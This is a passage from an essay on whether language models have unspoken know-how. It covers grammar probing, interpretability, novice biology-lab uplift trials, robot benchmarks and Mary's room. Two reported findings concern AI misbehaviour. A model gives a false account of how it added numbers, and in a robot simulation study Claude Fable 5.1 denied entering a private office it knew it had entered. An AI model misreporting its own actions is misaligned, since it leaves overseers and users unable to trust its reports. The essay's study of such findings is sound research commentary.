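Language models also weaken the case for the collective kind. Collins counts building a machine that does a task as one way of making the knowledge behind it explicit, and machines now write fluent prose. But their developers didn't first write down the rules of good prose, and nobody can read those rules off the billions of numbers inside a model. The models learned language mostly from examples, so language is a good place to look for skills they exercise without describing.

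### Grammar in a model's probabilities

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole sentence:

*P*(*w₁* … *wₙ*) = *P*(*w₁*) × *P*(*w₂* | *w₁*) × … × *P*(*wₙ* | *w₁* … *wₙ₋₁*)

Length and rare words also lower the probability a model gives a sentence, so a low probability doesn't show that the sentence is ungrammatical. Researchers therefore use *minimal pairs*, two sentences that differ only in the point of grammar being tested, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The model passes if it gives the first a higher probability. Since a model writes by choosing among probable words, this comes close to testing the skill of writing grammatically.

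The other method is to show the model both sentences and ask which is better. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, pointed out that this also tests whether the model can understand the question and report a judgement. Some linguists had concluded from such questions that GPT-3 and ChatGPT lacked basic knowledge of language. Hu and Levy compared the two methods on six models of that period, and measuring probabilities generally gave equal or better results. The two methods agreed less as the wording of the question moved further from continuing the sentence.

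Models have become better at answering such questions since then. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models on 1,048 pairs of English sentences, both by comparing the probabilities each model gave the two sentences and by asking the model about them in eight different ways. All the models did better than chance by both methods. Those with fewer than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) did better when probabilities were compared, while the larger ones did better when asked.

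But the two methods often disagreed about particular pairs. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, on a scale where 0 means that two sets of answers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 means that they always agree. If each method picked the right sentence 85% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of the pairs. A kappa of 0.25 would raise this to about 81%. So a model's answers provide some information about its probabilities, but when it gets a pair wrong by one method, it often gets the same pair right by the other.

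Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, such as one that differed only in the random numbers at the start of its training. They found no evidence that they did. The answers seem to draw on what the model has learned about English, which similar models largely share, rather than report its own probabilities.

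Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, extended the comparison to 101 languages, with 121,305 pairs that test whether verbs and participles agree with their subjects. They measured how much more accurate each model was when scored by probability than when asked. In the seven languages with the most text on the web, this gap fell from 22.8 percentage points in the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 to 3.8 in the largest, among versions further trained to follow instructions.

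In the languages with the least text, the gap was small at every model size, but only because the models had learned so little. Even the largest Gemma 3 preferred the right sentence in 62% of those pairs, where guessing would give 50%, so it had hardly any unreported knowledge.

These are Chen and Jumelet's averages over all 101 languages for the largest model they tested in three families:

| Model, after instruction training | Right by probability | Right when asked | Gap in percentage points |
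|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 79.2% | 57.3% | 21.9 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 79.5% | 74.0% | 5.4 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 76.1% | 82.3% | −6.2 |

The negative gap in the last line comes mostly from damage to the probabilities, so it does not show that Gemma 4 has become better at describing grammar than at using it. Before the instruction training, Gemma 4 scored 85.6% by probability and 84.4% when asked. Both scores fell after the training, but the first fell much further. For example, the trained model gave "Many details remains to be worked out" a higher probability than the correct version. The training may also have made probabilities a poorer measure, because it teaches a model to write replies to a user, and a bare sentence is an odd reply.

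Chen and Jumelet tested only agreement, which is a small part of grammar, and they switched off the models' ability to reason before answering. With reasoning on, the models might have answered better. Even so, the results suggest that the gap Hu and Levy found was largely a limitation of smaller and older models, at least in languages with plenty of text.

### Describing a different method

A model can also do a task correctly but describe a different correct method from the one it used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together these gave 95.

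When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and the model had presumably learned to explain it from people's explanations. But it had learned to add by adjusting to whatever helped it predict text. The researchers traced the two calculations using a simplified stand-in for the model, so their picture is approximate, but nothing in it resembled carrying a 1.

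People also misdescribe their own skills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ball players who believe they keep their eyes on the ball until they catch it, when in fact their eyes jump ahead to where the ball is about to be. They still catch the ball because the skill doesn't depend on the belief.

The model's answer should be marked right if the question is "How does one add 36 and 59?", which is an ordinary description item, but wrong if the question is "How did you add them?", which asks for a report of what happened inside the model. A benchmark that tests only whether the model can add could ignore the explanation and check that the sum is 95.

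### What AlphaZero could show grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, is a purer case because it has no language and so can't describe anything. It learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any human player, but it would score zero on a test of description items.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract some of AlphaZero's chess knowledge. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept only the patterns that they could teach to a weaker version of the program through examples and that were not already common in human games.

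Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, then tried to solve new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. Some of the improvement could be due to warming up or luck, because there were only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves.

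The grandmasters learned from the moves, so nobody had to put the concepts into words. Jason Stanley uses a similar case to defend intellectualism. A punch-drunk boxer who can't explain his technique can still go through the motions and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." Stanley thinks the boxer is expressing knowledge of a fact. AlphaZero can't even say "this is the way", but it can give the demonstration. Whether or not intellectualism is right about know-how, a tester has to include the moves as part of the answer.

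### Detecting a hazard and reporting it

Researchers sometimes also look for knowledge that appears in neither a model's descriptions nor its performance. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 400 texts that each either described a patient or were a message from one. Physicians had judged that 144 of these involved a hazard, such as a dangerous combination of drugs. The model wrote a free-text reply to each, and a program searched the reply for words that signalled urgency. By this measure, the model caught 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%.

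Basu and colleagues also trained a *linear probe*, a simple statistical classifier, to tell hazardous cases from harmless ones using the model's internal activity as it read them. The probe scored 98.2% on a measure called AUROC. They subtracted one figure from the other and reported a gap of 53 percentage points "between what the model knows and what it does".

Subtracting one figure from the other makes no sense because they measure different things. The 45.1% is the share of hazards caught in the replies. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so it doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a case hazardous. A doctor could rank all her patients perfectly by risk but send only the most serious 45% of the true emergencies to hospital. Her AUROC would be 100%, yet she would catch only 45% of the emergencies. That gap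 would come from setting her threshold too high, so there would be no hidden knowledge to explain.

For a fair comparison, one would set the probe's threshold so that it raised as many false alarms as the replies did and then count the hazards it caught. The replies raised 40 false alarms among 256 harmless cases, or 15.6%. The published figures are enough to work out a minimum. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of hazards caught against the share of false alarms. Let *t* be the share caught at 15.6% false alarms. To the left of that point the curve can't be higher than *t*, and to the right it can't be higher than 1, so

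0.982 ≤ 0.156*t* + 0.844

This makes *t* at least 0.88, so at the same rate of false alarms, the probe would catch at least 88% of the hazards, about twice as many as the replies do. A large gap therefore remains after the correction.

Other problems shrink it. The word search missed replies that recommended urgent action in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". When Basu and colleagues refined the search, the share of hazards counted as caught rose from 45.1% to 72.9%, so the original search had wrongly counted more than a quarter of the hazards as missed.

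The cases also came from two sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients. A probe that detected only whether the physician had written a case would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Authorship alone can't explain the actual probe's 0.98, but it may have contributed. Testing the probe on only the physician's cases would show how much.

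Even a perfect probe would not show that the model can use the knowledge, because the probe learned from the physicians' labels and may pick up information that the model never uses. Basu and colleagues tried to make the model use it by pushing its internal activity in the direction that separated caught hazards from missed ones. At the highest strength, this recovered 19 of the 79 missed hazards and lost 4 of the 65 that the model had caught. At a lower strength, it gained five and lost five. Ryle's man could recite a road distance but not calculate with it. Qwen seems to have had much of its information about hazards in the same way, so that information would not have made its advice to patients safer.

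### Unsaid and unsayable

A skilled person who fails to describe a skill may only need a better question, or someone else to describe it. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, using tutors who teach mathematics to children. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step framework, with a list of options at each step. The tutor should identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind that strategy.

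Cho and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract experts' way of thinking from 320 conversations in which a pupil had made a mistake, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. GPT-4o produced eight steps. The researchers then gave different guidance to different groups of 85 to 99 people who had never tutored mathematics, and asked them to reply to pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for how caring they were.

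Without guidance, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. They scored 0.43 below with the experts' own framework and 0.09 above with GPT-4o's account of the experts. The conversations seem to have been essential, because guidance that GPT-4o wrote without access to them worked no better than the experts' framework.

Most of the gain was in how caring the replies were. GPT-4o's second step was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies in that group opened with something like "Good try". The group's replies were not significantly more useful than those of the novices who had the experts' framework. To check GPT-4o's scoring, eight experienced tutors rated 40 other replies, written by GPT-4o or by the original novice and expert tutors. Their scores agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, but nobody measured whether any child learned more. In a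 separate test where GPT-4o wrote the replies, general tips from university teaching websites helped it about as much overall as the guidance from the conversations did.

So the paper's title is too strong. An expert tutor who was asked how to begin could surely have said "with some encouragement", and encouragement was among the many options in the experts' framework. In Collins's terms this was relational tacit knowledge, which the experts didn't emphasise because they didn't realise how much a beginner needed to hear it. The study is good evidence that an outsider who watches experts at work can identify things they failed to emphasise, but not that a model can put into words what people find impossible to say.

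A model's failure on a description item may have equally ordinary causes. When Llama 3 was asked which of two sentences had the right subject-verb agreement, it scored 57%, where guessing gives 50%, but it assigned the right sentence a higher probability 79% of the time. Someone who tested it only by asking would conclude that it could hardly make a verb agree with its subject. We can't infer from a failed description that the skill is missing, just as we couldn't infer its presence from the correct definitions in the Potemkin study or the correct calculations in the bandit study.

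A model that can't describe a skill may simply lack it, just as most people who can't explain how to play the violin can't play it either. A tester who suspects that a model has a skill it can't report needs to give it a task that uses the skill, as Milner did when she gave HM a drawing task.

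## Do text scores predict success in physical work?

In February 2026, two research teams published studies of novices who used language models for biology. The models helped the novices a great deal with work at a computer but made little measurable difference to their work in a laboratory.

### At a computer and at a bench

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight benchmarks. Five benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, one asked for short written answers, and two required longer work at a computer. The novices worked either with several language models or with the internet alone, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, they scored higher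 than the experts, who worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to language models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and received only safety training. They knew what they had to achieve but had to work out how themselves. The scientists who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

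The tasks stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that can't reproduce on its own. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only four people with models (5.2%) and five with the internet alone (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The top of that interval is just below the bottom of the other study's. The two studies' ratios measure different things, so this comparison is not a formal test, but it would be odd to treat them as estimates of the same effect.

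Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the difference for growing cells is close (P = 0.059). People with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps came in sequence and a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. In an analysis planned after seeing the results, they pooled all the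 tasks and estimated that models made success on the core tasks 1.32 times as likely, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35, so a modest benefit is the most plausible reading.

Only nine people in the whole trial completed all three core tasks, so a couple more in either group would have changed the main result. Participants had to succeed with the cells before attempting the virus, so everyone who produced the virus had passed two of the three tasks. If success with the virus had been unrelated to success with DNA, about four people would have completed all three. More did, presumably because some participants were good at all the tasks.

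Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may be better than text at showing things like how healthy cells look. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with models came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that they were missing out.

### What forecasters expected

The models in the trial had done very well on written tests. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's researchers, wrote for METR, which evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants could use o3 as much as they liked.

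Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's main result. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. These are the median forecasts, along with the rates that the trial's planners had assumed when deciding how many people to recruit:

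| Who | Internet alone | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the actual rates, mostly because they misjudged how well novices would do with only the internet. They expected nearly a third to succeed. They expected access to the models to raise that rate by a factor of only 1.3, which is about the same as the pooled estimate, but with only 17 virologists, the match could easily be a coincidence. The superforecasters' forecast for novices with only the internet was nearly right, but they misjudged how much the models would help.

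After learning the result, the forecasters expected 7% of people with AI models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

### Wrong before they picked anything up

The models seem to have helped the novices most with growing cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor at the bench. They didn't help with assembling DNA, although much of that task takes place at a computer. These task success rates don't fit well with the idea that the novices had all the information they needed and lacked only manual skill.

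Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked into this for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They read the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks of the people who had models. Before the hands-on part of the DNA task, these people had to choose on paper which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen the right pieces because their requests for materials included those pieces. But many had also requested several others, and then used the wrong ones.

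Rodriguez and colleagues counted again, using what each person did in their last attempt:

| What happened to the 77 people with models | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Made both choices correctly but failed at the bench | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people therefore reached the hands-on step with a plan that could have worked. The 12 are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of all 56.

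Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%, since nobody knows how the others would have done with the right plan. The true figure is probably lower, because people who chose carefully on paper were probably also more careful with their hands. Manual skill mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with the right plan still failed, but nearly twice as many went wrong earlier, when choosing a plan.

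There is good evidence that the models failed to prevent the mistakes, but weaker evidence that they caused them. The transcripts contain a lot of wrong advice, and Hong and colleagues had also noticed that models often recommended the wrong sequences. But the recount covers only the group with models. The people without models did about as well on this task (18% against 16%), so they may have made the same mistakes. A recount of their notebooks would help settle this.

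SecureBio also had a position in this debate. Nine days before the reanalysis, its scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) had warned in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on lab inexperience to protect against misuse. They point out that people use "tacit knowledge" for any know-how an experiment requires. That usage causes confusion here, because choosing pieces of DNA does not involve Collins's somatic knowledge, which depends on what a body can do.

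According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. If everybody who requested materials had made the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have assembled the DNA, or 32% instead of 16%. But only 18% of the group produced the virus, so at most 18% could have completed the whole core sequence unless they had also become better at producing it. The forecast of 7% for a repeat in 2026 may be too low, but better advice about DNA wouldn't by itself raise the success rate to the planners' 40%.

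### Teaching a skill and having one

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what any AI safety evaluation measured and what claims that supports. Both biology studies measured how well people did. Righetti says a trial like Active Site's measures the combined effect of what a model can do and how well participants can use it.

A novice benefits only if the model has the right information and she asks for it in a way that elicits it. She then has to recognise a good answer and carry it out. If she fails, the final result doesn't show which step went wrong. About 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, for example, so when they were unsure how their cells looked, the models had only their descriptions to work from.

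People fail to use some of a model's knowledge even when a task involves no manual work. In the computer-based study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, even though a novice could in principle have matched the model by copying its answer into the form. In the laboratory, a correct answer was useful only to someone who could act on it.

So the trial is evidence about language models as teachers. It provides the direct test that the benchmark of how-to instructions lacked, because people tried to follow the advice. But someone can teach a skill without having it, like Pat, the ski instructor whose students won medals for stunts he couldn't do. Even if every novice in the trial had succeeded, the result wouldn't have shown whether a language model could grow cells itself, and their failure doesn't show that either, because testing it would require giving the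 model a body.

### Giving the model a body

Anthropic has used the same robot dog to test Claude both as a help to people and working alone. In August 2025, two teams of employees who weren't roboticists tried to program the dog to fetch a beach ball, one with help from Claude Opus 4.1 and one without. On the four tasks that both teams completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other took 361. Opus 4.1 couldn't do the job on its own. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that a later model, Opus 4.7, did the same four tasks alone in under ten minutes.

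Most of that work was programming, such as connecting to the dog's camera. Opus 4.7 still couldn't get the dog to push the ball home with enough control, and neither could the programs the employees had written. But after some practice, the employees could do it with a hand controller by watching the ball drift and correcting for it.

How much physical skill a language model seems to have depends on the interface between it and the robot. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested several language models on kitchen tasks with a simulated arm. When the models chose each movement, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. They did far better when a separate network, trained to move the arm, proposed movements that they could accept or change. On familiar tasks, though, every language model did worse than that network alone, because it kept overruling good suggestions.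 A cursor that gave the identity and distance of the object it pointed at raised one model's success from 6% to 32%.

Speed is another obstacle that written tests don't measure. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the models decided what to do. Controlling a legged robot directly in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, but the models made only one every few seconds. Even with the pauses, none of them got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor.

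General language models have improved since then. The clearest results are in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands in ten tasks. For each task, it had five practice attempts and then ten scored attempts, in rooms it hadn't seen. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

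GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But together, the models got five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. A written benchmark on housework would hardly have predicted that pattern, since explaining how to load a washing machine is about as easy as explaining how to use an abacus.

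In one task, the robot had to deliver checkmate in one move, using its hand to move the piece. A failure might not reflect the model's chess ability, because the model may have chosen the right move and the robot then dropped the piece.

Artificial Analysis kept only the notes and programs that a model wrote during its practice attempts, and started each scored attempt afresh with a copy of those files. The model could therefore carry over what it had learned only in writing. This is close to what Ryle's good chess player tried to do for the bad one, and here it seems to have worked reasonably well. But much of the writing could be program code, which the model can run, whereas a written note could not have steadied HM's hand.

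Robots also do well with models trained specifically to control them. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. According to a Chinese news report (凤凰网科技, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026), a humanoid robot sorted metal brackets with 96% success on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

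Google DeepMind didn't publish the number of attempts or how long they took. If there were only 25 attempts, with one failure, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. The robot's task was also narrow. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rates in laboratory tests of more varied work were 93% for closing a toolbox (up from 0% with the previous model), 75% for taking down a hanging mug (up from 29%) and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan (up from 0%).

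### The same models in text and in robots

The largest comparison of models' text scores with their robot scores is *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations. Playground combines results from many robot benchmarks into one rating. It compared the ratings of 21 language models with their scores on 13 coding benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.81, so the models came in much the same order on both. The correlations between soldiers' written and hands-on tests were all 0.61 or lower.

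However, the models control the robots by writing programs, so the coding benchmarks already test much of what the robot benchmarks do. The coding benchmarks are text-performance items, so the correlation is weak evidence of whether a model that can *describe* a physical task can do it. The 21 models also differ from one another far more than soldiers in the same job do, which probably raises the correlation.

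Coding scores don't predict the newest models' robot ratings well. In Playground's rating, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of beating a rival on the same benchmark by ten. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which makes its odds about nine times as good as expected. Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 190 points higher than predicted. General intelligence scores don't explain these gaps either. Between Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, by contrast, coding improved a great deal but the robot rating rose by only 70 points.

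Playground suggests that some companies have begun training their models specifically for robots, but says that public results can't establish the cause. If so, this is roughly what one would expect of a skill that takes practice. A forecast of robot performance based on last summer's coding scores would have been badly wrong about the two best models. The best models are still poor at much real work. On the hardest tasks of one benchmark with physical robots, the top language model fully completes one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115.

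A simulated test called RoboColiseum measures some of the abilities involved in physical work separately. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that four leading language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space. All four lost to the best specialised model at general handling, which included opening doors and pouring. In one case, a language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When someone added an instruction to hold the pot by its handles, the model lifted it without trouble.

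The article concludes that the model lacked physical common sense, but any of these models could surely have said that you lift a pot by its handles. The model seems to have had this information but not used it when it was needed, as with the biologists' hints to GPT-6 Astra.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, though of good conduct more than skill. The researchers put five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then in control of a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. With the robot they often didn't, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The situations were designed to provoke failures, so these results aren't estimates of how often a household robot would behave this way.

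They attribute much of the difference to the models' failure to understand their surroundings. A written scenario states who is in the room and what is on the table, while a robot has to notice these things through its camera. This can't explain all of the difference, because in 62 of 100 simulations where Claude Fable 5.1 knew or suspected that it had entered a private office, it denied having done so.

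## Can a system trained on text be acquainted with anything?

A model trained only on text has never seen a kitchen, a toddler or Lisbon, so it isn't acquainted with any of them in the ordinary sense of the word. But philosophers have proposed at least three different requirements for acquaintance, and a language model may do better on some than on others.

### Awareness, contact and singular thought

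Russell and his followers think acquaintance requires direct awareness of the object, which they usually take to be conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone in pain who gets absorbed in a conversation and stops noticing the pain. If the pain continued all along, acquaintance is the relation to it that she lost during the conversation and regained afterwards. Richard Fumerton thinks this relation holds between a self and its object, while Laurence BonJour thinks the awareness is built into the experience itself. On either view, a language model that isn't conscious isn't acquainted with anything, and nobody knows how to establish whether one is conscious.

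In the ordinary sense, being acquainted with something requires causal contact with it through perception. A woman who grew up in Lisbon is acquainted with the city because she saw its streets and heard its trams. A text-only model has received information about Lisbon only through people's writing, so it is clearly not acquainted with the city in this sense. A machine with a camera might be, even if it had no conscious experience.

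Other philosophers care most about *singular thought*, the capacity to think of a particular thing without describing it. A man who looks at a cup and thinks "that one" doesn't need a description that fits only that cup, even if an identical cup is beside it. Names may work in a similar way. If so, a text-only model might think of Lisbon itself and not just of whatever city fits certain descriptions, provided it can think at all.

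People, too, can have one of the three without another. Someone who sees a thing without being conscious of it has contact but not awareness. A vivid dreamer may be aware of colours that nothing around her is causing. On many modern theories of names, a reader can think of Bismarck without having perceived him.

### Mary and the tomato

The best-known case for testing these ideas is one that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary, a brilliant scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. Then she leaves the room and sees a red tomato. Jackson argued as follows:

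1. Before she left, Mary knew every physical fact about seeing red.
2. When she sees the tomato, she learns something.
3. What she learns is a fact.

According to the knowledge argument, there is a fact that isn't physical, so physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* counts this among the most discussed arguments against physicalism, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* identifies nine controversial assumptions behind it.

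One problem with a non-physical fact is that it seems to have no effects. When Mary gasps and says "So that's what red looks like", her words have ordinary causes in her brain, and she would apparently have said them even if there were no such fact. Jackson later abandoned the argument, largely for this reason. Some physicalists say that Mary learns an old fact in a new way, like a man who sees burning trousers in a mirror and then realizes they are his own.

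David Lewis, also a physicalist, agreed that Mary learns something but denied that it is information. *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (Lewis, 1983) uses the example of Vegemite, a yeast-based spread. No lesson in chemistry or physiology teaches people what it tastes like. Lewis argued that lessons give information, which rules out possibilities, whereas knowing what Vegemite tastes like consists in abilities. Someone who has tasted it can recognise the taste again and can imagine it. By imagining it, she can predict whether she would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis, 1988) lists the abilities as remembering, imagining and recognising the experience.

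Lewis suggested that people "might be rather like" an imaginary machine with two parts. One is a data bank that stores the information people give it, reasons about that information and answers questions. The other is a device that makes a template of any pattern someone shows it, then uses the template to recognise the pattern later. The machine might have a full description of a pattern it has never been shown and still be unable to recognise it, because nothing in its design turns descriptions into templates. When someone shows it the pattern, it gains an ability but no information.

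Earl Conee gave a third account, on which Mary gains acquaintance with red rather than a fact or an ability. The encyclopedia article *Knowledge argument* quotes his requirement that a person be familiar with a thing "in the most direct way that it is possible" to be aware of it. For a colour, the most direct way is to experience it. Mary had only read about red, so she becomes acquainted with it when she first sees it.

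Conee's account is close to what most people would say about Mary, but it leaves out that once she sees red, she seems to know the answer to a question, namely what red looks like. Being acquainted with a colour isn't the same as knowing an answer, since a baby is presumably acquainted with red without knowing any answers. Conee could reply that Mary already had all the answers and lacked only acquaintance, but then it is odd that she would so naturally say she had found something out.

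### If knowing what red is like is a skill

On Lewis's account, Mary gains know-how, so a tester should be able to look for it in her performance. She could see a shade of red once, without learning its name, and later try to pick it out from other colours. Jackson and Conee could accept success as evidence that she knows red, but for Lewis the abilities it reveals are part of knowing red.

A written test would be much less useful. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, points out that if Mary reasoned perfectly, she might already be able to answer in the room every question about red that she could answer after her release. At best, she might answer some of them faster. A real person would probably find some questions easier after seeing red, but a verbal benchmark can't rely on that when testing a system that has read far more about colour than anyone has.

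The performance test also has limits. A sorting machine that throws out green tomatoes recognises red in some sense, but Lewis meant the ability to recognise an *experience*. He thought an experience such as pain is whatever state plays a certain causal role, including causing the judgement that one is in pain. On that view, the machine would need a state that did most of what seeing red does in people, of which sorting tomatoes is only a small part. Someone who rejects Lewis's theory of experience could accept that a machine had all the outward abilities and still deny that it knew what red was like.

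Success wouldn't prove past contact either. The opponent in Lewis's Vegemite example allows that artificially produced traces of the taste would teach someone as well as tasting Vegemite does. A woman who acquired such traces through surgery might pass every recognition test without ever having tasted it.

Performance can also miss what someone knows. People can see the difference between two very similar shades side by side but not remember either shade precisely enough to recognise it the next day. While Mary looks at one of them, she surely knows what that exact shade is like, yet she can't pick it out later. Michael Tye and others have raised this against Lewis, and it seems to me—

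as it does to them—a serious problem for the claim that abilities are all there is to knowing what an experience is like. *Knowing what it's like* (2023) draws a milder conclusion, that such knowledge comes in degrees, from approximate to exact. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite may then know roughly what it tastes like, perhaps from eating something similar. A text-only model has no similar taste to start from.

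Sam Coleman objects in *Why the ability hypothesis is best forgotten* that Lewis has the order wrong. Mary can recognise red tomorrow because she found out today what it is like, so her new knowledge explains her new ability. That leaves open whether the knowledge is factual, which is the question Lewis was trying to answer. Lewis could reply that only a template comes before the ability, and that a template isn't knowledge.

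Lewis's account also connects the dispute about acquaintance with the one about know-how. If know-how is a kind of knowledge-that, as intellectualists believe, Mary learns a fact after all, and the reply to Jackson seems to fail. Daniel Stoljar considers this objection in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience* (2015) and suggests that Lewis can answer it. Wolfgang Schwarz observes that by "information" Lewis most probably meant ruling out possibilities. On that reading, an intellectualist could answer the objection by saying that Mary comes to grasp an old fact in a practical way, which rules out no further possibilities.

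### Knowledge without experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul is best known for arguing that people can't know what a life-changing experience, such as becoming a parent, will be like until they have had it. In 2026, she granted that language models have "instrumental knowledge" without perception or experience. She and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim had earlier argued that a model's appropriate answers are evidence that it has inferred the structure of the task, and that this structure may reflect real things and processes.

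Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, replied that this treats a language model as an agent when it is only a model. A weather model predicts rain, but only the forecaster who uses it knows that rain is coming. They also rejected the suggestion that language models have causal understanding. The comparison with weather models was more persuasive when language models only answered questions than it is now that they carry out long tasks and correct their own mistakes. Still, pursuing a goal that somebody else has set may not make a system a knower.

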